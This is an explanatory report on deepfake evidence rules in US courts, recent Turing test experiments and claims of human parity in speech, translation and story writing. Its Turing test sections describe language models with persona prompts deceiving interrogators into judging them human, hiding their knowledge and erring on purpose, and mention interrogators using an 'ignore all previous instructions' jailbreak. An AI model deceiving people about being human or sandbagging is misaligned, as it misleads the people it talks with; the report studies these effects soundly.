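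Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a version that does this more explicitly. A challenger would need a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI had generated or materially altered the item. The offering party would then have to prove authenticity to the standard in the committee's draft. Courts would routinely consider technical screening, expert help, the item's origin and who had held it, without treating any single tool as decisive.

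| | What the challenger must show | What the offering party must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), now in force | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it | That it is more likely than not authentic, once the challenger has made that showing |
| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's proposal | A specific reason to believe that AI generated or materially altered it | That it is more likely than not authentic, once the challenger has given such a reason |

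Their threshold sounds easier to meet. A challenger might meet it by pointing out that the landlord has only a copy of the file and can't explain where the original went, even though this doesn't show that the recording is probably fake. But a challenger with no specific reason for suspicion would still fail.

The law professor Rebecca Delfino made a more radical proposal, which was to have judges decide authenticity instead of juries. She argued that studies were starting to show that jurors can't detect deepfakes, and told Law360 that the committee had dismissed her idea "out of hand" (Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). Her proposal would avoid the threshold for challengers, but judges would still need some evidence other than the recording.

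### The case for waiting

The main argument for leaving Rule 901 unchanged is that federal judges have seen few disputes over deepfakes. Furman suggested a survey in November 2025, after several judges wanted to know how common they were (Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*). The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, then surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges. Of the 931 judges who responded (about 45%), only 15, or 1.6%, had encountered a deepfake challenge.

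Opponents of a new rule also point out that courts have long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs, and that anyone who knowingly offers a deepfake commits a crime. The Justice Department considers the existing rules adequate. Shapiro warned that the draft might encourage parties to raise deepfake claims, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She added that the technology could be very different in two years.

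Furman accepted that courts had handled forgery well but thought AI fakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect and especially powerful when jurors see or hear them. Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, also says that part of the problem is how widespread and easy to use the technology is, and asks whether the legal system needs new authentication rules.

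The survey is weaker evidence for waiting than it appears, because it counted challenges rather than fakes. It would have counted false accusations against genuine videos but missed any fake that fooled everyone. If people in court are as bad at spotting fakes as the participants in these studies, there would be few challenges even if fakes were common.

One judge's reply to the survey described a fabrication that went unchallenged well into a criminal case. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and someone faced a federal indictment in Texas for something that never happened. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason in the court record, and the fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. Brinsa notes that nobody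 has established that generative AI made the material, so even a strong challenge might not have met the terms of the draft rule.

The survey also covered only federal courts. Furman expects deepfakes to appear more often in state courts, for example in family cases, and many states model their rules on the federal ones. Among the judges who had not yet seen a deepfake challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering one, much as the draft does, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

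Undetected fakes make the count of fakes unreliable, but they are a weaker reason to adopt draft Rule 901(c), because it applies only when someone challenges an item. To catch fakes that nobody suspects, courts would have to require proof of origin in every case, which the committee has rejected as too burdensome. The draft rule would mainly help when someone has grounds to suspect an item but the ordinary rule would still let the jury see it.

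Delay also has a drawback because rulemaking is slow. Furman told the committee that even if it published the draft in the summer of 2026, the rule couldn't take effect before 1 December 2028. The federal defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment, but other members thought that was premature. Furman proposed that the committee consult AI experts and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting instead, and no member objected.

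The October symposium was supposed to evaluate whether draft Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot AI deepfake evidence (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). But work on the rules has stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Rule 901(a), which has a low threshold, therefore still applies.

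### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people discredit genuine evidence. A defendant caught on a real video can call it a deepfake, and the claim sounds more plausible because people know that such fakes exist. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's participants tended to dismiss genuine video, which suggests that some jurors may be receptive to such claims, although the participants had been asked to look for fakes and jurors usually haven't.

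The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks judges can already control general claims that nobody can believe anything they see. Rule 403 lets them exclude evidence that would mainly confuse or prejudice the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel argued without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

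These powers limit what lawyers can present and argue, but they can't remove doubts that jurors bring with them. A juror who has seen hundreds of AI videos may wonder whether a recording is real even if no lawyer suggests it's fake. In a criminal trial, that doubt could be enough for an acquittal if the recording is the main evidence.

The Iowa Supreme Court considered a deepfake claim in *State v. Amyda*, which it decided on 9 October 2026. Brown (2026) describes the case in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and couldn't establish the file's history.

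The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how someone had made the recording. The court disagreed and held that a video's distinctive characteristics and the surrounding circumstances can authenticate it. The defendant also objected that the video was a copy and that AI can produce convincing fakes. Iowa generally allows copies unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Defence counsel cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, so the court found no such question and upheld the conviction.

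The woman's testimony was valuable partly because of what she recognised. A generator can produce a bedroom and a tattooed hand, but whoever used it would have to know what that bedroom and that tattoo looked like. The details are therefore stronger evidence if few people knew them, and weaker if photographs of them were on social media. This reasoning can still work when fakes are flawless, because it depends on what a forger could have known rather than on whether the video looks real.

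If Iowa had a rule like draft Rule 901(c), the defendant's general claim about deepfakes would probably have failed under it too. A sworn denial might have made the case harder, because if the judge had accepted it as sufficient evidence of fabrication, the prosecution would have had to show that the video was more likely than not authentic, without a device or a file history. The woman's account might have met that standard because it was so detailed, but according to the committee's note, recognition ordinarily won't. A rule meant to keep out fakes could exclude a genuine recording from a victim who cannot find out how it was made.

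In deciding how easily a denial should trigger an inquiry, courts choose between two kinds of error. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recordings are flawless fakes, and that the person shown in each one truthfully denies it is real. Another 200 people falsely deny genuine recordings. If a sworn denial is enough to trigger an inquiry, courts will investigate 210 recordings to reach the ten fakes, and some parties with genuine recordings will fail to prove they are genuine. If a denial isn't enough, and nobody has other evidence, all ten fakes will reach a jury. Phone records, other witnesses or proof of where someone was at the time might separate the honest denials from the false ones, but examining the recordings more closely won't, because the fakes are flawless.

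In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council released an updated document on AI and digital evidence to help federal judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The Canada Evidence Act has a low threshold for authenticating electronic documents, similar to Rule 901(a). But it also has a best-evidence rule, which a party can satisfy by proving the integrity of the system that recorded or stored the document. A shop can do this by showing that its camera system was working properly, without asking anyone whether the footage looks real. This is harder for someone who, like the woman in Iowa, received a video from an unknown device.

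## The Turing test after machines pass it

Alan Turing proposed measuring a machine's success by whether people mistake its output for the real thing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he described a game whose results anyone could count.

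### The imitation game

In Turing's game, an interrogator first exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The benchmark is therefore how often a man passes as a woman, which need not be 50%. Turing left some details open, including whether the machine should imitate a woman or just a person. Most later researchers have settled on a person.

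Typing hides looks and voices, but the interrogator can ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of two five-digit numbers. The sample answer to the sum arrives after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would give it away.

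Turing thought success in the game would count as evidence that a machine could think, but he accepted that failure would prove little, since a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions, so machines would pass at least 30% of the time. The 30% figure was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the test, as *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out, but people often treat it as the pass mark.

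Turing also mentioned a two-party version with only one witness. He compared it to an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it by heart. Many researchers have used this version because it is easier to run, but a 50% pass rate in it doesn't mean that judges can't tell machine from human, as it does in the three-party version. In an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, which Wellyanto and colleagues recount, judges called the best version of GPT-4 human 49.7% of the time. They called real people human 66% of the time, so they weren't guessing. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.42, at which judges should pick out the human in about 62% of human-machine pairs.

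### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report the two experiments from their 2025 preprint and add a third. For the first two, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness.

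The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that their speed wouldn't reveal which witness was the machine. The analysis covers 1,023 games. A typical conversation with a witness had only eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator.

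The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the game's instructions and recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In the third experiment, 205 people recruited through Prolific played 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 instead.

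The table shows the pass rates.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
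| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have met Turing's forecast but fallen short of 50%. The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate. One could object that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so it needed no prompt. They concede that the models could not easily determine on their own what behaviour would seem human.

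### When the machine seems more human than the human

A pass rate of 73% is odd, because a perfect copy of a person should score 50%. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that, by the test's logic, a machine should never outperform people, so a score above 50% means that the researchers ran the experiment incorrectly. They add that nobody paid the interrogators for right answers, and that even the 1960s chatbot ELIZA won almost a quarter of its games.

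Careless judging can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate. Inattentive interrogators would choose at random, which would pull the rate towards 50% but not past it. The interrogators must have noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the people and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Jones and Bergen say the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or clashes with their idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged even ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. The human witnesses were given no character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that these witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

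### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. In the five-minute games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were writing style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%).

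The interrogators' popular approaches were less effective than some they rarely used. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, though the few who did so may have been better judges in general. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Verdicts were also more accurate when the interrogator judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. To pass, a modern machine has to hide how much it knows, as Turing expected machines would have to do with arithmetic.

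Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often didn't consistently help people identify the machine. With written text, by contrast, frequent chatbot users are good at spotting AI. Recognising a chatbot's usual prose may be less of an advantage when a prompt has told it to write like a teenager.

### A test that almost nobody got wrong

Temtsin and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and tried to follow Turing's instructions closely, with three players and no time limit. All but one of their participants identified the machine. Rahimov and colleagues put the detection rate at 97%, which, with one miss, implies only 30 to 40 judgements.

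The machines differed as well as the time limits, so the unlimited time may not explain the whole gap. Jones and Bergen's interrogators correctly identified the human in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona and in 79% against GPT-4o without one. GPT-4o is closer in age to GPT-4 Turbo than GPT-4.5 is. About 52 of the 70 points between 27% and 97% therefore also appear within Jones and Bergen's data, where every machine had the same time limit. That leaves roughly 18 points for the extra time, the choice of participants, their motivation and luck.

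Jones and Bergen's third experiment is a better test of the effect of game length, because LLaMa used the same persona in five-minute and 15-minute games. Among participants from Prolific, its pass rate fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the longer ones. The extra time may have helped interrogators, but the drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages did no better than those who exchanged fewer.

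Rahimov and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the test's design by using the same machine in two settings: Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with a persona prompt. In a two-minute chat with a single partner, 18 of 41 people (44%) recognised it. In five-minute games with a person and the machine side by side, 22 of 31 (71%) did. The second group also had to pass a quiz on the instructions and earned a bonus for a correct answer, so the two settings differed in several ways.

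The two percentages also measure different things. In the short chats the partner was always the machine, so 44% is a hit rate without a false alarm rate. If the same people would have mistaken about 18% of real humans for machines, their d′ would have been about 0.78, which predicts 71% correct on pairs. The change of format could therefore account for the whole difference, even if nobody got better at spotting the machine.

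### Newer models, other languages and other voices

A machine seemed more likely to fail the Turing test in Finnish than in English, because models learn from much less Finnish text and spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted in advance that Finnish judges would beat chance. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

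The model wrote its own persona after the researchers described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model credible. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes changes their mind and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. This weakens the objection that a machine passes only because a clever researcher tells it how to behave. The researchers did add one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model because length can be a clue.

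Slang misled the judges here too. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human, and was right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. In earlier experiments, language had been the most reliable way to catch people pretending to belong to a group. Judges who probed the known weaknesses of language models did better than those who relied on language.

With so few judges, this result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 67%. A machine "passed" if accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve in a small study. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but everyone was judging and answering at the same time, and judges asked only about five questions on average. Interrogators sent about twice as many messages in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games.

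| Three-party test | Machine | Time | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with a persona it wrote itself | No limit | 47%, with 8% undecided |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B with persona | 5 minutes | 71% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B without persona | 5 minutes | 93% |
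| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | No limit | 97% |

Machines have been less successful at passing as human in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that judges took real English speakers for human 87% of the time, the best of 11 speech systems 38% of the time, and GPT-4o 26% of the time. In speech, judges can use timing, tone and pronunciation as well as words. Many of the systems tested date from 2024 or 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

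### Whether passing shows intelligence

Philosophers argued about what passing the test would prove long before any machine passed it. Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine with a gigantic list of every sensible conversation lasting up to, say, an hour. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds the conversation so far in its list and sends the next line. It would pass only by looking things up, and the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who wrote the list. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers, not just on what the answers are.

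The machines that pass today cannot be working from a stored list of replies, as Block's imagined machine does. Suppose an interrogator could sensibly say any of 1,000 things at each turn. The four turns of a typical five-minute game would then allow a trillion sequences, and the 11 turns of a 15-minute game would allow 10³³, far more than any computer could store. The models must be building replies to conversations they have never seen. Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but he needed it only to be possible in principle. So the experiments don't refute his conclusion, although they make it less likely to apply to GPT-5.

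John Searle (1980) asked readers to imagine someone who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to put together symbols that a Chinese speaker would read as natural answers. The person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also only manipulates symbols according to rules.

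Searle's argument assumes that the machine passes the test, so no pass rate can count against it. Turing had earlier considered a similar objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that a machine would have to feel emotions and know what it had written. Turing replied that nobody can check this about other people either, and that we follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. Whether to extend the convention to machines is a question about the convention itself, which more conversations with them won't settle. Segersven and Henttonen add that critics who call fluent conversation surface mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes. This is a fair point about ability, but it doesn't answer Searle's objection that a machine could pass without understanding anything.

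Robert French (1990) thought the test was too hard because an intelligent machine could fail it for lack of human experience. People have countless associations that they never learned deliberately, which French called subcognitive. An interrogator could ask a group of people beforehand how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, then ask both witnesses and see whose answer was closer to the group's. French expected such questions to expose any machine that hadn't lived in the world as humans do.

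Language models pick up associations from what people write, without having a body or a childhood, and in these results questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to identify them. However, Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Neither study used French's method of comparing answers with a poll, so a patient interrogator might still identify a machine that way.

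A more common complaint is that judges are gullible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Communications of the ACM that language models are "deeply flawed imitators" that fool people through the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind in a simple program. ELIZA's 23% score suggests that he is right about some judges. But the effect can't by itself explain how GPT-4.5 beat real people, because an interrogator who sees a mind in everything still has to choose between two witnesses. The complaint is stronger if it means that people judge whether someone is human by style, as most interrogators did.

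Defenders of the test stress that nobody can prepare for it. The questions in an ordinary benchmark are fixed, so a model may have seen them or something similar in training, but an interrogator can follow up a strange answer or return to a contradiction. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) contrasts the interrogator, who helps to design the experiment, with a detector that receives a finished essay and can use only the evidence in it.

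This is a good argument for the test as Turing described it, but interrogators who spend four messages on someone's day and hobbies hardly use that freedom. The models have shown that they can get through a casual conversation with a stranger who suspects them, which takes a good deal of social skill and knowledge of how people talk. Passing is much weaker evidence of an ability to reason, which interrogators rarely tested.

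### Harder versions and other tests

Extra time alone seems to do little to improve the game, although lengthening it is the obvious change. The evidence includes the 15-minute experiment and *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which found that the length of an online group discussion had no significant effect on whether readers could tell that AI had written it. But those readers couldn't ask questions. Hours of questioning might show whether a machine can remember what it has said and avoid contradicting itself. Jones and Bergen suggest such tests partly to measure how well a model could sustain a long deception.

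The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. It must also rank at least as high as two of the three people when the judges order all four candidates by how human they seem.

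Two hours gives a judge time to ask much harder questions, but the extra time won't add much if the judge spends it on small talk. Three judges are also very few. A machine that fooled each judge only 30% of the time would fool two or more of them in about 22% of trials, although it would also have to do well in the ranking.

Better interrogators would probably make a bigger difference. Jones and Bergen recommend recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying for correct answers, and letting people practise with feedback. These steps should help somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues found that short written answers from GPT-5 contained plenty of clues that ordinary people missed. An interrogator who knew those clues and how to provoke them could do much better than the undergraduates in San Diego.

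If experts could tell the machine from a person but ordinary people could not, whether it passed would depend on whose judgement mattered. The experts' success would show that the machine still differs from people in some way, but it would do little to help an ordinary person who meets the same machine on a dating site.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) replaces the human interrogator with AI models, which read 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts and try to identify the human. This makes the test cheap and easy to repeat. But the models can't ask their own questions, so the test loses the main advantage of Turing's design.

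Another way to make the test harder is to have the machine imitate one particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that drew on ten years of one author's private messages, then had it chat with that author's friends and colleagues. Asked to identify the author, seven of ten interrogators chose the system over a friend pretending to be the author, and 13 of 20 chose the real author over the system. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The rules also banned questions about shared memories, such as last year's birthday present, although a suspicious friend would probably ask those questions first.

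Some researchers want to stop testing for imitation altogether. An article in *Science* by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, summarised in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), proposes asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable, and whether its use benefits society. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports that speakers at a Cambridge conference called for tests of how a model learns and what processes lie behind its behaviour. Such tests would at least address Block's objection that answers alone don't reveal how a machine arrived at them.

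Tests of specific abilities are better than the imitation game for most practical purposes. A hospital choosing software to read scans needs to know how many tumours it finds, not whether it could pass for a radiologist in a chat. Such tests can also show that a machine is better than any person, whereas in Turing's game it would have to hide this. But each test covers only a narrow range of tasks, and developers can train for it. These tests also don't measure whether a machine can make people believe it is human.

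### The ability to pass as a person

Jones and Bergen say the test measures substitutability, which is whether a system can take a person's place in a conversation without the other person noticing. This matters whether or not the machine thinks, because a company might use such a system to replace staff who answer short enquiries, and a fraudster might use one to talk to thousands of victims at once. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones considers it "relatively easy" to prompt models to be indistinguishable from people and thinks we should be much less confident that strangers online are human.

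The two-party version suits this purpose better than it suits testing intelligence, because its interrogator, like someone who receives a message from a stranger, has nobody to compare the other party with. The recipient of such a message also has no warning that a machine may be involved, and so is probably easier to fool than the interrogators in either version. A test of this kind would be useful evidence under California's companion chatbot law, whose standard is whether a reasonable person would be misled. It would also be relevant to websites that use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, which work only if machines fail to pass for people.

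Turing test results go out of date as people change their idea of what machines are like. The Finnish judges trusted slang because they thought a language model couldn't produce it, and interrogators in the United States made similar assumptions about rudeness and sarcasm. Once enough people learn that chatbots can write this way, the same persona may start to look suspicious. GPT-4.5's 73% score therefore applies to American interrogators in about 2025, and the same model might score lower against people who had since spent a year talking to such chatbots.

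## Human-parity claims for speech, translation and writing

In a Turing test, interrogators try to pick out the machine. Developers of speech and translation systems more often ask people to rate the output, then compare those ratings with ratings of human work. If they find no difference, they say the system has reached "human parity".

### Opinion scores and side-by-side comparisons

The basic measure for synthetic speech is the mean opinion score. Listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), a scale telephone engineers have long used to judge call quality. The developer then compares the system's average with the average for recordings of a human speaker.

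Listeners judge each clip partly against the others they hear, so scores from different tests aren't comparable. If a test includes some very poor voices, a good synthetic voice and a real one may both get close to 5, which hides the difference between them. Comparative scores reduce this problem. The listener hears a recording and a synthetic version of the same sentence, then scores the synthetic one from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 meaning equally good.

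Mean opinion scores and side-by-side comparisons can give different results. In a 2018 paper by Shen and colleagues at Google, their speech system Tacotron 2 had a mean opinion score of 4.53, against 4.58 for professional recordings. But in side-by-side comparisons, listeners showed a small but statistically significant preference for the human voice, with an average score of −0.27 for Tacotron 2.

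A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. The p-value is the probability of chance producing a difference at least that large, and researchers usually require it to be below 5%. In 2022 a Microsoft team led by Xu Tan defined a speech system as having human-level quality on a set of sentences if its ratings don't differ significantly from those of human recordings. The team's system, NaturalSpeech, averaged −0.01 against recordings of an audiobook reader and met the definition.

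### Why finding no difference doesn't prove equality

Suppose a developer collects 20 comparisons between a synthetic voice and a human one. The average score is −0.3, a slight preference for the human, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Even if the voices were equally good, about 28% of such tests would give an average at least that far from zero (p = 0.28). The difference isn't statistically significant, so the developer could claim parity. With 400 comparisons and the same average and standard deviation, the p-value would be below 0.001 and the same voice would fail.

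A developer who wants to claim parity therefore has a reason to run a small test. An equivalence test removes that incentive by putting the burden of proof on the developer, who first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then has to show that the real difference lies inside it.

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. One must rule out that the system is worse than the human by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by that much. The developer can do both by checking whether the 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the real difference, lies entirely within the margin. The table applies a margin of 0.2 to four hypothetical tests, all with a standard deviation of 1.2.

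| Comparisons | Average score | p-value | 90% confidence interval | Usual test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.30 | 0.28 | −0.76 to +0.16 | "Parity" | Not shown |
| 400 | −0.30 | Below 0.001 | −0.40 to −0.20 | Worse than human | Not shown |
| 400 | −0.05 | 0.41 | −0.15 to +0.05 | "Parity" | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | −0.05 | Below 0.001 | −0.07 to −0.03 | Worse than human | Equivalent |

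With only 20 comparisons, the developer couldn't pass the equivalence test even if the average were zero, because the interval would still stretch from −0.46 to +0.46. In the last row, the voice is worse than the human one, but by too little to matter.

The margin is a matter of judgement. Tacotron 2's −0.27 is outside a margin of 0.2 but inside one of 0.5, so developers should choose the margin before they see the results. They also have to account for repeated scores from the same listener. Twenty listeners who each make 20 comparisons provide less information than 400 people who each make one, because each listener's tastes affect 20 of the scores.

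Researchers who study machine-written text also often infer parity from a null result. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) compared stories by OpenAI's GPT-4 with popular stories from Reddit. GPT-4's stories scored significantly higher on narrative complexity and empathy and were "statistically indistinguishable" on everything else. The paper concludes that GPT-4 matches or exceeds the quality of the Reddit stories. The higher scores support this directly, but the other results show equality only if the confidence intervals are narrow.

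*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between how they judged human texts and texts from six language models. With that many judgements, the margin of error should be roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, provided the mix of human and machine texts wasn't very lopsided. So it is reasonable to say these readers could hardly tell the texts apart, though the sample size supports that claim much better than the p-value does.

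### The dispute over Chinese–English translation

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters saw one sentence at a time and scored how well each translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. The scores for the system's translations and for professional translations did not differ significantly.

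Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators, some of whom compared single sentences and others whole documents. On single sentences, the raters thought the machine conveyed the meaning better in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. On whole documents, they preferred the human translation by 52% to 37%. They found the human translations more fluent in both settings.

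Some translation mistakes show up only when sentences are read together. One article repeatedly mentioned a service on the messaging app WeChat for getting badly parked cars moved. The human translator used the same English name each time, while the machine used three different ones, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might seem acceptable on its own, but a reader of the whole article would think it described several services.

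Toral and colleagues found another problem in 2018. About half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, so these sentences were easier for the machine. The human translators did better than the machine on text originally written in Chinese.

The 2018 systems are long out of date, and general-purpose language models now compete with specialised translation software. The 2024 report from WMT, the field's main annual contest, was subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", and the 2025 report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Claims of parity for translation in general therefore mean little in 2026 unless they specify the languages, the kind of text and the human translators. The older results are still useful for designing a test, because better machines make fewer obvious mistakes within a sentence, so the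 comparison depends more on the whole document.

### Untrained readers and GPT-3

Clark and colleagues reported in 2021 that untrained people could no longer identify text from the best language model of the time. They asked paid online workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. The workers were right about 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% when it was GPT-3, its successor.

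The researchers then tried briefly training people with instructions, annotated examples or pairs of texts to compare. The most effective method raised accuracy only to 55%, and the improvement wasn't consistent across stories, news and recipes. People often cited the same feature for opposite conclusions, some as proof of a human author and others as proof of a machine. Many also looked at spelling and style more than at whether the content made sense.

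Clark and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on untrained readers to evaluate machine-generated text. Their result pointed to a problem with this method of evaluation, because GPT-3 still made factual and logical mistakes that a careful reader could find.

### Human and AI short stories in 2026

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested readers on much stronger writing in *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. They used three stories by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. In the main experiment, 1,682 adults each read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told half of them correctly whether a human or ChatGPT had written the story,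 and told the other half the opposite.

In two experiments, another 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to identify the human author. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other (Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026)). Sears and Weisberg describe this as no better than chance, but the readers who scored 39% probably did worse than chance, like the interrogators who faced GPT-4.5. If the 905 people were split about evenly between the experiments, guessing would produce a result that low less than once in 100,000 tries. People who knew more about AI did better, while people who knew more about fiction did not.

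The two kinds of story also weren't interchangeable, since readers rated ChatGPT's 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Someone who always guessed that the better story was the machine's would probably have been right more than half the time. Most people seem to assume the reverse. In a statement quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg says people underestimate AI because they think creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience.

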